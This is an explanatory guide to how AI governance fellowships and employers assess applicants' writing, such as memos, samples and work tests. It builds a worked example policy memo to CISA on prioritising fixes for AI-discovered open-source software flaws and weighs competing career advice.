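# Policy Memos and Writing Samples in Hiring for AI Governance Jobs

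## What employers, fellowships and courses ask applicants to write

AI governance is the work of deciding how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of advanced AI. (Companies also use the phrase for their internal compliance work, which is a different occupation.) People in this field work in think tanks, government offices and AI companies. Some of them got in through fellowships, which are fixed-term placements that train newcomers and introduce them to employers. A good part of the job is short analytic writing, so organisations often judge applicants by their writing, and career advisers tell people to prepare a policy memo. Whether that is good advice depends first on what applicants have to write and when.

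A policy memo is a short document, usually one to four pages, that tells a named decision-maker what to do or know about one problem. A policy brief is also short, but it is public and explains a policy problem and possible responses for a wider audience. An op-ed is a short opinion article that argues for one position to the public. Two other terms refer to parts of an application rather than kinds of document. A writing sample is an existing piece of writing that the applicant submits. A work test is a job-like task that the employer sets, usually with a time limit. A memo can serve as either, though many work tests don't need to involve one.

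People use the terms "policy memo" and "policy brief" loosely. In *AI Governance*, a master's course at Aalborg University in Denmark, students write a "policy brief" of 2,000 to 3,000 words addressed to the Danish Minister for Digitization. Apart from its length, this is a memo, because it is written for a single named reader. Applicants should check the intended reader and word count before relying on the label.

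### Samples, tests and coursework

Applicants who send a writing sample choose the topic, take as long as they like and may have had an editor. The employer sees their best work but cannot tell how long it took, and will struggle to compare it with another applicant's sample on a different subject. A work test gives every applicant the same question and time limit, which makes comparison easier. It also takes time for both applicants and employers, and several organisations pay applicants to complete theirs. Coursework serves as practice, and employers see it only if the participant sends it to them. Sometimes it produces a finished piece that the participant can later use as a writing sample.

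Think tanks in Washington may ask research applicants for a writing sample along with a résumé and cover letter, and may also give them a timed writing test. Horizon (2026), an American non-profit that helps people into technology policy jobs, coaches members of its nine-month Career Accelerator on all three documents, presumably because they will need them to apply for jobs. Horizon does not ask for a writing sample in applications to the Accelerator itself. Applicants send a CV of at most two pages and answer questions about their motivation and experience in up to 200 words each. They can also submit a proposal of about 1,000 words for career funding of up to $100,000.

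### One selection process in order

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in London and Washington, runs three-month fellowships in which each fellow does a supervised research project. Selection for its Summer Fellowship 2025, which had a stipend of £11,000, had three rounds: a written submission, a paid remote work test and an interview.

By the following round GovAI had put something new in the middle. Applicants to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* who got past the written submission faced an automated assessment of about 20 minutes before they could reach the work test. The step is still there in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, which pays £12,000, and in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which pays $21,000. GovAI now describes it as a test of abstract reasoning. An applicant to either fellowship goes through these steps:

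1. a written application;
2. for those whom GovAI selects on the application, the reasoning test;
3. a paid, remote work test, with invitations in August;
4. a remote interview and reference checks in September, with decisions in October.

GovAI counts the first two steps as one round. The reasoning test involves no policy writing, so GovAI can reject a strong writer at that point having read none of their writing beyond the application form.

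The number of applicants probably explains the change, though GovAI gives no reason for it. In its advertisement for a *Director of Operations*, GovAI wrote that its seasonal fellowships receive more than 15,000 applications a year, up from roughly 500 three years earlier. When recruiting a *Hiring Associate*, it described the puzzle as finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000, or one in 500. GovAI does not publish how many applicants reach the work test, but it can hardly pay thousands of people to take one, so most applicants presumably write nothing for GovAI beyond the first form.

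GovAI tells applicants that its work test is remote and paid, but it does not publish the topic, format, time limit or fee, and it does not call the test a memo. Fellows' later work offers a weak hint about the test. Their projects can end in a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, but memos are not listed. If the test resembles that work, a research summary or a critique of someone's argument would fit at least as well as advice to a minister. Applicants who have practised only memos therefore risk being unprepared.

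GovAI changed its hiring for longer positions in the same way. In 2025 the process for its one-year Research Scholar post consisted of a written application, a paid remote work test, and two interviews with reference checks. For 2026 GovAI added the reasoning test, and some research areas now require a second paid work test. Candidates for the more senior Research Fellow track may also have to write a detailed research agenda for their first two years.

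GovAI announced four selection stages for its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* but listed only three, none of which is a work test. An accidental omission seems more likely than a change of policy, since the winter fellowships include the test.

### How other programmes do it

The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. For the 2027 cohort, Horizon uses written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Ogar (2025) reported that Horizon capped written answers at 200 words in the previous year's round and that graders do not know whose application materials they are reading. Horizon does not publish the length of the Fellowship's work test. The job board Rise listed a three-hour limit in 2025 for the work test in the separate Career Accelerator.

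Horizon teaches memo writing after it has chosen its fellows, in a part-time remote course that runs from January to March, so it evidently does not expect everyone to arrive with the skill. In April and May, the fellows still have to persuade a host organisation to take them. Horizon gives them introductions, comments on their applications and help with interviews. A writing sample could well matter more at this stage than in the application to Horizon.

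In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mostly on the most advanced AI systems, was filling ten places at $15,000 each. In the first step, applicants answered set prompts, and IAPS assessed them mainly on those answers, with identities removed. It told applicants not to send a cover letter and declined requests to meet hiring staff. It asked them to spend no more than two hours on the answers, but the notice mentioned no timer, so the exercise was something between an application form and a work test.

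For its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which has up to 45 places, IAPS now sets a written task only for applicants who pass the initial application stage. They also record a short interview, and the last stage is a live interview. IAPS gives no subject, time limit or fee for the written task. It doesn't treat strong writing as essential for every fellow, because some will run workshops or help assess grant applications instead of doing research.

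The clearest request for a policy memo comes from a programme that is not specific to AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs fellowships that bring scientists into US policy work. In AAAS's *The STPF Application*, a former fellow explains that semi-finalists are notified around February and then have one week to write a one-page memo on a topic chosen from the selection committee's list. The former fellow wrote about training scientists in public communication, addressed the memo to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, and had to defend the choice of topic at the interview. Semi-finalists also give a presentation at the interview, which can include material that did not fit in the memo.

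Collins left that post in 2021, and the committee's reading material included a federal plan from 2018, so the account describes a round from those years and AAAS may have changed its rules since. A week is generous for one page; the author reports once having as little as 30 minutes to write a one-page document in a policy job. The author also tells semi-finalists to send drafts to everyone willing to read them. With that much time and outside help, the AAAS memo resembles a writing sample on a set topic more than a timed test.

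Government offices that hire directly are harder to generalise about. The No10 Innovation Fellows scheme, which brings technical experts into the British prime minister's office, first asks for a CV and a short covering letter. Candidates then have an introductory phone call and take a technical test, which they can do remotely. The test takes about four hours, longer than Horizon's Accelerator test allows, and nothing suggests that it includes a memo. But the scheme recruits people with experience of applying AI, so it is a poor guide to how a ministry or a congressional office picks its policy analysts.

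These programmes also do not show how common memo requests are, because they are prominent, publish their application steps, and in most cases exist to bring in newcomers. Only a count of job postings across think tanks, agencies and companies could show how often employers ask for memos.

### What courses set

Courses and part-time programmes ask for a memo more openly, usually after admission. The GovAI U.S. AI Policy Program takes about five hours a week for twelve weeks and mostly admits people who already work in government or at think tanks. Candidates begin by giving six brief answers on GovAI's online form. Under GovAI's published rules, participants can list completion on a résumé only if they attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short policy memo or op-ed, and pass an interview-based exam on the material.

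The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on Capitol Hill, has a similar requirement in its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, an eight-week course for conservative policy professionals. Fellows work from time to time on a short policy memo or a project. A mentor guides them through the drafting, and they present an overview to the group in the second half of the programme. Fellows who choose a project might not write a memo.

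BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit that runs free online courses on AI safety, is a common first stop for people new to the field. Its earlier course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, ran for twelve weeks in 2024 and let participants write a memo but didn't require one. They spent eight weeks reading and discussing, then four on a project of their choice, with weekly feedback from others working on similar projects. Luke Drago's *AI governance project ideas* sketched five projects for participants who needed one. Four would end as a paper or blog post, and the fifth as a website that tracks government action on AI.

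BlueDot's current course, *Frontier AI Governance*, is shorter, with about 40 hours of reading, exercises and live discussion over six units. BlueDot tells participants to come ready to write, but the published curriculum lists no memo. The closest item is an exercise in the first unit called "Briefings", which could be written or spoken. Participants write at some length in the last unit, *Finding Your Leverage Point*, for which BlueDot suggests setting aside an hour or two. They write about what they now believe about AI governance, what they think needs doing, and what they personally should do in the next 30 days and six months. They can use bullet points, and their readers are the other members of the discussion group. The exercise may well help someone choose a career, but it won't produce a page of advice to a decision-maker that they can send to an employer.

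University assignments are closer to real policy memos. Stanford University requires the non-law students in one AI governance course to write a policy memo and a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words. They write the memo in groups of up to three, which makes it an awkward writing sample because an employer will want to know which sentences the applicant wrote. The Aalborg students present their briefs to the class for 15 to 20 minutes and take questions. The course then publishes the briefs on its website, so graduates can link to them.

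## How a policy memo is built, with a worked example

Policy memos have the conventions they do because the reader has to make a decision with very little time. Judge-Lord's *Policy Memo Template* (2023) tells public policy students to write for someone with ten minutes before the next meeting. In the AAAS advice, a former fellow imagines a staff member reading the page on a crowded Metro train.

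Officials who read memos tend to want them short and direct. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Practitioner Insight*, a collection of short interviews, Dan Koh, then chief of staff at the US Department of Labor, wants the question and the state of the debate in a page or less. Mike Firestone, then policy chief to the mayor of Boston, allows about two pages and looks for the decision needed and the reason for it. Ann Hardman of the State Department finds that new drafters write like academics, building up to their conclusion as a mystery novelist does. Nick Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer, told Harvard Kennedy School that the best memo is "painfully short" and makes clear whether the reader is getting a briefing, a proposal or a request for a decision. He also warned that a memo is sometimes the wrong tool. These officials were all describing memos written on the job, and an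 assessor comparing applicants may judge a memo differently.

### From an issue to a problem

A writer needs to identify a problem before drafting a memo, but beginners often have only an issue. *How to write policy memos* (Brodsky, 2022), a set of slides for Harvard Kennedy School students, gives the shifting geopolitics of the Arctic as an example of an issue, and the US government's lack of tools to protect its interests there as the matching problem. Unlike the issue, the problem is something a reader could be asked to fix. Brodsky has students check that their reader can solve the problem, and by what means. Judge-Lord adds that readers must see themselves as having the authority to act. For example, a legislator can propose a law, but an agency official cannot.

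AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. This is an important issue. Suppose the memo's reader is the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA already ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to follow the obvious advice, which is to fix the most dangerous flaws first, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *100.000 CVEs*. Agencies must ask whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw.

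The order does not cover maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after open-source software and have to write the fixes. The director can help them decide what to fix first.

### The memo, part by part

The indented passages and the table below form one short memo. It is an illustration, and nobody has sent it to CISA.

The header names the person who can make the decision. Its date shows how current the facts are, which matters here because the number of flaws changes daily.

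> **TO:** Director, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
> **FROM:** [Name], policy analyst
> **DATE:** December 5, 2026
> **SUBJECT:** Decision needed on which AI-found flaws open-source projects should fix first

Next comes the bottom line up front, the convention of stating the conclusion or request in the opening lines. A weak opening might read:

> Advanced AI models can now find vulnerabilities faster than ever before, which creates both opportunities and challenges for cybersecurity. This memo considers several possible responses.

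The director of a cybersecurity agency knows all of this. A reader who stopped here would have no idea what to approve. The rewrite:

> AI tools are reporting flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers can check and fix them. CISA should start a pilot by January 1 to tell 20 heavily used projects which reported flaws to fix first, beginning with any already under attack. From that date, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw.

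The director can now say yes or no, and the last sentence explains why the decision is urgent. Putting the problem before the recommendation fits Brodsky's view that readers aren't ready for a solution until they know what it fixes. The MIT Communication Lab would put the recommendation first, but the order matters little when both are in the opening paragraph.

The problem statement should explain what is going wrong and why nobody has already fixed it. Judge-Lord finds that almost every student memo neglects the second part. In this example, much of the reason is the labour of checking possible flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October, the AI company Anthropic's flaw-finding programme had more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of them, which it blamed on limited human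 capacity. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking.

> **Maintainers have to find the serious flaws themselves**
> CISA told federal agencies in June which flaws to repair first, but its directive does not cover open-source maintainers, who have to check each report before they can rank it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 recent reports from Anthropic and rated six as low severity.

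The heading states a finding, as the MIT Communication Lab advises, so that someone who skims the headings still gets the argument.

The memo's evidence has to hold up when a sceptical reader checks it, and some of the figures need care. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, according to Cornelißen, so the memo should name whose count it uses. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* makes clear that this ratio compares flaws first seen under attack with flaws published, so some of the attacked flaws may date from earlier years. Google's researchers count far fewer. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August.

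The figure most likely to mislead is the number of fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's own dashboard, which has 629 fixes because it includes those from maintainers who never replied to the report. A careful memo gives both counts. Many reports may also be recent, since VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic made 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 public entries after 8 September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and uses the lower count to criticise Anthropic.

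> **Attackers use only a small share of flaws.** VulnCheck, a security company, counted more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, double the total for 2025. It has evidence of attacks on roughly 1,400 of them (1.4%). On November 2, Anthropic's ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic's broader count of fixes is 629.

Judge-Lord asks students to judge every option on every criterion and to leave out options that are easy to dismiss. The rejected options should be the reader's next best choices. Syracuse University adds that policymakers need to know who would gain and who would lose, which is the reason for the last column.

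| Option | Would it reduce attacks soon? | Can CISA start now? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all confirmed repairs | Partly; most of the money would go to flaws with no known attacks | Probably not without new money from Congress | Taxpayers, and users who must install more patches |
| Rank repairs, with flaws under attack first | Yes, if CISA learns of attacks quickly | Yes, as a voluntary service | CISA staff, and users of software with low-ranked flaws |
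| Ask AI companies to send reports more slowly | Doubtful; attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime | Yes, but companies can refuse | Users whose software stays unrepaired for longer |

An option to fund repairs for every recorded flaw would be a straw man, so the table limits the option to confirmed flaws. Even those repairs can cause disruption as well as cost money. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, and that the rush to patch may have contributed to a series of outages in November.

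The case against slower reporting comes from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic is shortening its deadlines because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. But it also agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending one project a large batch of reports, so the third option is a reasonable fallback, which Brodsky wants memos to include.

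> **Recommendation: approve the ranking pilot**
> The pilot directs scarce repair time to the flaws most likely to cause harm, and CISA can offer it under its current powers. If too few projects join, CISA should ask AI companies to limit how many minor reports they send each project per month.

A recommendation without an implementation plan leaves the reader to work out what happens next. USC Libraries' *Organizing Your Social Sciences Research Assignments* says the plan should include the person responsible, a time frame and a way to measure success.

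> 1. By December 12, CISA's vulnerability team invites 20 projects to share their reports of unfixed flaws in confidence.
> 2. By January 1, the team ranks the reports. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting come first, then those that score worst on the June directive's other tests.
> 3. On March 31, the team checks whether these projects are fixing serious flaws faster than in 2026. If they aren't, the pilot ends.

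The last part answers the objection that the reader is most likely to raise.

> **A list of known attacks always lags behind the attacks**
> In November, attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws being listed. By December 4, none of the eight OpenEMR flaws under attack was on CISA's own list. The pilot should therefore accept evidence from security companies and rank exposed, easily attacked software highly even before anyone attacks it.

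The OpenEMR case comes from Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, who observed the attacks on decoy systems. It is a single case, and Baines works for VulnCheck, which publishes a rival list. Still, VulnCheck's broader data also show attackers speeding up. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The objection is even stronger for unpublished flaws, which will rarely have any attacks to observe, so the pilot cannot rely on attack evidence alone.

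The finished memo would fit on about two pages. It has no cost estimate, and the director would probably ask for one before approving anything.

### One page, no recommendation, or a public audience

A one-page memo has room for four parts: the main message, brief background, evidence, and a conclusion that covers implementation. The AAAS fellow and the MIT Communication Lab list nearly the same four. The comparison of options no longer has its own section. In the CISA memo, the table would become a sentence such as "Paying for every repair would need new money, and slower reporting would give attackers time to find the same flaws."

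In the summary, the AAAS fellow called training in science communication an "urgent and relatively low-cost solution" for building a more diverse scientific workforce. The fellow points out that the rest of the page then needed a cost figure and evidence that the workforce lacked diversity. An applicant with one page should therefore make few claims in the first line. The fellow also advises choosing a familiar topic over one that might please the committee, and stopping the research early to leave time for writing. The fellow notes that this is one successful applicant's opinion.

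Judge-Lord sets a different one-page exercise that suits interview preparation. Students fill half the page with presentation points and the other half with short answers to likely questions.

A briefing memo informs the reader without recommending anything, so its bottom line is a finding: "Recorded software flaws have doubled in a year, but attackers are known to use fewer than 2% of them." The writer would cut the recommendation and the pilot's timetable, and could use the space for what remains uncertain and what to watch next, such as Anthropic's change of deadlines in January. Think tank writers sometimes use the memo format for a broad readership. *A coherent framework for technological competition with China* (Engelke and Weinstein, 2022) is addressed to "Technology Policy Strategists" and draws on a private workshop to improve policymakers' understanding. It has no single named reader,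 so it is closer to a policy brief with a memo's header.

An op-ed needs bigger changes. Its readers don't have to read it and mostly can't carry out the proposal, so the writer has to interest them and argue for one position. The writer would move the OpenEMR case from the end to the first sentence: "Within a day of learning about flaws in software that holds patients' medical records, hackers were breaking in." The writer would also cut the table and the dates for CISA's staff. *Policy Memo Writing Tips* (2015), from Princeton's public affairs school (SPIA), warns memo writers against the emotional rhetoric of op-eds and speeches. An applicant who turns an op-ed into a memo by adding a header will probably keep too much of that rhetoric.

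### Where the teachers disagree

Brodsky calls footnotes uncommon in memos, though she lets students cite sources in the text or in endnotes. Judge-Lord requires references, prefers endnotes, and doesn't count them towards the page limit. The MIT Communication Lab tells writers to keep the full source of every figure ready. Much of the difference is due to the setting. An official can ask a colleague where a number came from, but a teacher or someone assessing an applicant has to check it on the page. Applicants are safer naming the source in the sentence and putting links at the end, unless the employer's instructions forbid it.

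The guides disagree more substantially about advocacy. Syracuse University wants a memo to give readers the facts they need to reach their own conclusions, and limits the writer's opinion mainly to whether a policy achieves its goals. USC Libraries says that most memos contain some advocacy and aim to convince the reader. But it also tells students to play down personal opinion, report evidence against their own proposal and let readers judge the facts. Both therefore accept a firm recommendation if the reader has enough evidence to reject it. The CISA memo meets this standard on the number of fixes because it doesn't rely on the lower figure alone, which would have made a more dramatic case.

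Teachers also differ on how much knowledge to assume in the reader. Sinai and the MIT Communication Lab assume no background, while Judge-Lord warns against repeating what the reader already understands. Judge-Lord's advice is better for a memo to a named official. The head of CISA doesn't need a definition of a software flaw but may never have heard of Anthropic's ledger.

A beginner with two pages and a deadline will find it much easier to defend a policy that has already been tried than a new one. Judge-Lord reports that the best student memos draw on studies of policies that other states have adopted, though USC Libraries encourages students to look for solutions that nobody has proposed or tried.

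### A memo from a real application

Aydemir (2021) published a sample memo, *Request for Creation of a Technology Analysis Council*, with a note that it was for a job application. The page does not name the employer or give the outcome of the application, and it is unclear whether the employer set the task. The memo is therefore useful for testing the conventions, but it is not evidence of what gets someone hired.

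Aydemir asks the White House to create a council on AI and other new technologies that would report to the vice president. The request comes in the third sentence, after two general ones about accelerating technology and growing risks. Cutting those two would have put the request first. The memo is addressed to the Office of the President rather than to a person, but that office has the power to set up a council. The memo is short, with clear headings and a section on limitations. It also includes two fallbacks, a presidential assistant for emerging technology and a larger role for CISA. Aydemir faults both for failing to coordinate the rest of government, so they are judged by the same criterion, although Aydemir never states it.

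The problem statement is weaker. Aydemir writes that the government has no mechanism for managing the effects of AI, which is closer to Brodsky's issue than to a problem. The memo doesn't describe a decision that went wrong because agencies failed to coordinate, so the reader can't tell what the council would have changed. The main support for the proposal is that a bipartisan national commission on AI had recommended such a council. Aydemir also cites a poll in which 83% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans wanted the federal government to intervene in the technology industry, but people can want intervention without wanting a new White House council.

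Aydemir weakens the proposal by comparing the council to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Reserve. Both can make binding rules, but the council would have no regulatory power, as Aydemir concedes in the limitations section. A sceptical official would ask what another advisory group could add to existing offices, and Aydemir spends only a couple of sentences arguing that their remits are too narrow.

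Implementation is almost entirely missing. Aydemir lists five priorities for the council but gives no budget, staff or timetable, and doesn't specify what the president should sign.

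## What people who hire look for, and three views on how to show it

An applicant should read what employers say they want before taking anyone's advice about writing. For its London research fellowship, GovAI looks for quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and team fit, or signs that the applicant could develop them. It doesn't say how it weighs these criteria or provide model answers, so the examples below only illustrate what a reader might notice.

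Quality of work means clear, insightful and even-handed research, and GovAI especially values strong reasoning and concise prose. The CISA memo was even-handed about the number of fixes, and its main insight was the connection between a gap in CISA's June directive and the flood of reports reaching maintainers.

Relevant expertise can take many forms, and GovAI has no strict degree requirements. In writing, expertise usually shows in details that an outsider would miss. A former software maintainer could say how long it takes to check a reported flaw. A China specialist could use an untranslated ministry notice.

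GovAI defines judgement as choosing well between research directions and having a good sense of which are feasible. Fellows have three months, so a plan to work out how the world should govern AI would probably count against an applicant. A more manageable question is whether US agencies are meeting their three-day deadline for the worst flaws. An applicant who adds that agencies may not publish the figures, and suggests another source, shows even better judgement.

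Team fit covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort expressing uncertainty and a serious interest in the field. Writers can show some of this by saying which of their claims is weakest and what would change their recommendation. But a finished page doesn't show how the writer takes criticism, so GovAI has to learn that from the interview and references.

Definitions of quality work vary with the job. In Washington, GovAI counts "research or policy advice", which suits a memo better than the London wording does. For people heading into events, operations or other non-research work, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* defines quality as performing at the highest level in one's own field, so an excellent memo won't help an events organiser much. Yet GovAI mentions under this same track that a past fellow wrote a series of memos to inform live policy, and IAPS also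 lists memos under its applied track. GovAI now tells people who want to communicate research to policymakers to choose the research track instead, because its researchers do their own policy engagement.

### What other employers say

IAPS mainly looks for demonstrated good judgement, together with an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Strong research and writing skills are a plus, as is experience in government or policy.

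The fullest first-hand account comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder with a team working on AI governance. In *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), recruiting lead Phil Zealley explains that applicants who pass the résumé screen usually go straight to a paid work test. Recruiters and the hiring team design the test together, and markers don't know whose answers they are reading. The tests check basic skills such as writing or technical knowledge, but they also allow different answers so that applicants can show creativity or strategic thinking. Zealley finds that the team often learns more from a good test result than from an impressive résumé or a strong interview.

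These tests don't have to resemble a memo. Coefficient Giving might ask a communications applicant to draft a reply to a reporter, and a research applicant to build a cost-effectiveness model from a set of documents. It also wants all staff to be clear about what they know and don't know, which is similar to the comfort with uncertainty that GovAI looks for.

An earlier recruiter at Open Philanthropy found that impressive résumés were surprisingly poor predictors of work test results. But people with weak résumés had presumably dropped out before the test, which would make résumés look less useful than they are. The recruiter had mostly stopped asking for cover letters because their varied formats made blind marking difficult.

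Markers also have a lot to read. GovAI describes a junior hiring job whose tasks might include sending a work test to fifty candidates. At Coefficient Giving, one test can take an applicant five hours, and marking a full round can take a week. A clear first paragraph helps a marker who has already read dozens of answers.

First-hand accounts are scarce for RAND, a large non-profit research organisation, and for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their job adverts describe what to send but not how it is assessed. The adverts do show that writing is only part of the application. CSET wanted its 2026 research analysts to write clearly for policymakers, have at least two years' experience of research and policy analysis, and know a statistical programming language. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) has higher minimum requirements: a PhD, a master's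 degree with three years of relevant work, or a bachelor's degree with five. A newcomer can't make up for missing those minimums with a good sample.

Published marking guides are rarer than published criteria, but two programmes have reported on their own selection. The ERA Fellowship, a research programme, asked all applicants in a subject area the same interview questions, some of which tested their reasoning about unfamiliar problems. According to *Hiring Retrospective* (2023), people with better written applications tended to interview better, but the interviews still changed the ranking considerably.

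The other is a course rather than an employer. In 2024, BlueDot Impact sorted the reasons for rejecting applicants to its governance course. The most common, at 37%, was that the applicant was too vague about how they would use the course to do good. Another 32% had misunderstood what the course was about, and more polished writing would not have fixed either problem.

### Prepare one or two polished pieces

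Jarom Gordon, a recent congressional intern on the staff of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, argues in a June 2026 article for its *Launchpad* newsletter that applicants should spend serious time polishing one or two very good writing samples. The employer may read only one, so a folder of average work helps little. Gordon also thinks a sample should look like the writing the applicant would do in the job.

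Gordon calls memos "the closest thing to a universal currency in policy" because nearly every employer wants people who can explain a complex issue clearly and present options. Interns who don't get to write a memo at work could write one in their own time. Abigail Linnington, a professor of international security, told Harvard Kennedy School in 2020 that policy writing is the main way junior staff and middle managers reach senior leaders, which gives employers another reason to check that a new recruit can do it.

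But Gordon doesn't recommend a memo for everything. A policy brief or blog post is often what gets someone considered at a think tank. For a job in Congress, a strong constituent letter (a reply to a voter who has written to the office) is more useful than a ten-page research paper. Employers' own instructions vary just as much:

| Job | What to send | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| CSET research fellow | Ideally policy research by the applicant alone; any sample of two pages or more is acceptable | CSET |
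| CSET research analyst | Any sample of at least two pages, such as a class paper | CSET |
| CSET communications lead | A blog post, press release or earlier project, written by the applicant alone | CSET |
| RAND AI policy resident | A paper or report that shows analytical and communication skills; a thesis or coursework is fine | RAND |
| Think tank with no stated format | A policy brief or blog post | Gordon |
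| Junior job in Congress | A constituent letter | Gordon |
| Policy job with no stated format | A policy memo | Gordon |

A one-page memo of the kind AAAS sets would be too short for CSET's research jobs. A group memo like the Stanford students' is also a poor choice for research fellow applicants, because CSET prefers sole-authored work from them, and it would not have been allowed for the communications lead job, which required a sole-authored sample.

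Neither CSET nor RAND mentions a policy memo among its examples of suitable samples, so "nearly every employer" looks like an exaggeration. Gordon was also writing a light-hearted guide for summer interns in Washington, not a study of hiring in AI governance. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government* does promise guidance drawn from conversations with hundreds of hiring managers, policy leaders and job seekers, but Gordon gives no figures on which samples lead to jobs. The advice to match the sample to the job is better supported than the advice to write a memo, because CSET asks for different things in its adverts for different posts.

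Gordon also advises interns to save copies of their best work and write down what they contributed while they still remember. They should ask at least two people to criticise their résumé and cover letter, ideally including someone who hires in the area where they want to work. It would make sense to have the writing sample checked in the same way.

### Publish regularly

Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast on China and technology, thinks applicants should write far more and do it in public. In ChinaTalk's *Policy*, a guide for people starting out, Schneider calls online writing the surest way to a first policy job. More people want these jobs than there are openings, so good grades in a relevant subject won't be enough. Employers want to know how applicants think and write, and whether they care about the subject outside assigned work. Sole-authored posts show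 all of this. Writing them is also practice and a low-stakes way to test the career, since students who don't enjoy researching and writing posts probably won't enjoy the job.

Schneider also points out that most good work reaches few people. Perhaps five people will know about an excellent report inside a consulting firm, but anyone in the field can find a post.

Schneider argues against pitching to *Foreign Affairs*, a prestigious magazine on international relations. It will probably reject a beginner's pitch, and if it accepts, its editors will make the prose blander and leave out charts and technical detail. The staff who draft laws are mostly in their twenties and early thirties, and Schneider doubts that many of them pay for subscriptions. A reader who likes a newsletter can subscribe and see the next post, but few readers will remember a magazine byline. Schneider estimates that a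 month of weekly posts on a narrow topic will attract about 100 subscribers from the field.

Christopher Parsons, a Canadian technology policy specialist, reached a similar view after almost 20 years of blogging. In April 2026 Parsons wrote that employers and supervisors often knew the blog before they met its author, and that it helped secure academic posts and consulting work. Few people write at length about a policy area without being paid, so those who do stand out. Parsons also suggests smaller forms of publishing, such as sending comments to a government consultation or parliamentary committee, which individuals rarely do, or summarising a hearing that no journalist covered and sending the summary to the people who spoke.

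Some employers do value published work. In another 2026 advert for AI policy researchers, RAND lists published research, analysis or commentary as a preferred qualification.

Posts are hard to take back, and someone might use an old one to block its author from a senior government job. Schneider thinks beginners should give this risk little weight, because early posts get little attention and people careful enough to worry about embarrassment are unlikely to write anything disgraceful. JD Vance became Donald Trump's vice president despite having once wondered whether Trump was America's Hitler. Anyone still nervous can start anonymously and claim the work later. Parsons takes harassment more seriously and also suggests a pseudonym, which the writer can reveal to chosen people.

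Schneider's reply deals fairly well with embarrassment but less well with partisanship. A politician who changes sides is a poor guide to how a congressional office will treat a junior applicant who spent last year attacking its party. Parsons says few employers expect an applicant's views to match their own exactly, but some views could still count against an applicant. There is also a tension in Schneider's case, because if hardly anyone reads a beginner's first posts, they are fairly safe to publish but won't get the beginner noticed. Parsons handles this better by suggesting that beginners send their work directly to people who might care about it.

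Both writers recommend what worked for them. The people Schneider names as examples succeeded, and nobody has counted the newsletters that didn't help their writers' careers. Schneider tells readers to heavily discount all career advice, including Schneider's own, because most people recommend the path they took.

### Build contacts, experience and political sense

Schneider's guide also contains some of the best evidence for the opposite view. Schneider concedes that people get most early-career policy jobs through connections and unpaid internships. Schneider says the dominant strategy for getting a conventional policy job in Washington is to live there, take a master's degree there and intern during term, though even that doesn't guarantee a job.

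Neil Chilson explains why writing may not be enough. He was a software engineer, a lawyer, and then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, and now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. In a May 2026 interview with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, he said that people without credentials can now contribute to public debate much more easily, but that credentials and experience still help people get in to see policymakers when the debate turns into policy action. An expert may not know which congressional committee to approach or who makes the decision. Someone who seems not to respect a staffer's time can quickly lose the credibility they earned through public writing.

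Chilson also thinks clear explanation persuades people only up to a point, because the writer has to understand what the other person wants. He describes newcomers from the AI world who propose state laws and assume that the attorney general, who may have other motives, will read the definition of AI as they do. This kind of mistake can ruin a well-written memo, so political sense matters even for applicants who never meet a policymaker.

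They can learn some of it from a website Chilson's team built. The site takes a draft AI law and uses AI to suggest how people such as an ambitious attorney general or a profit-seeking executive might exploit it. He finds the site especially useful for people new to policy.

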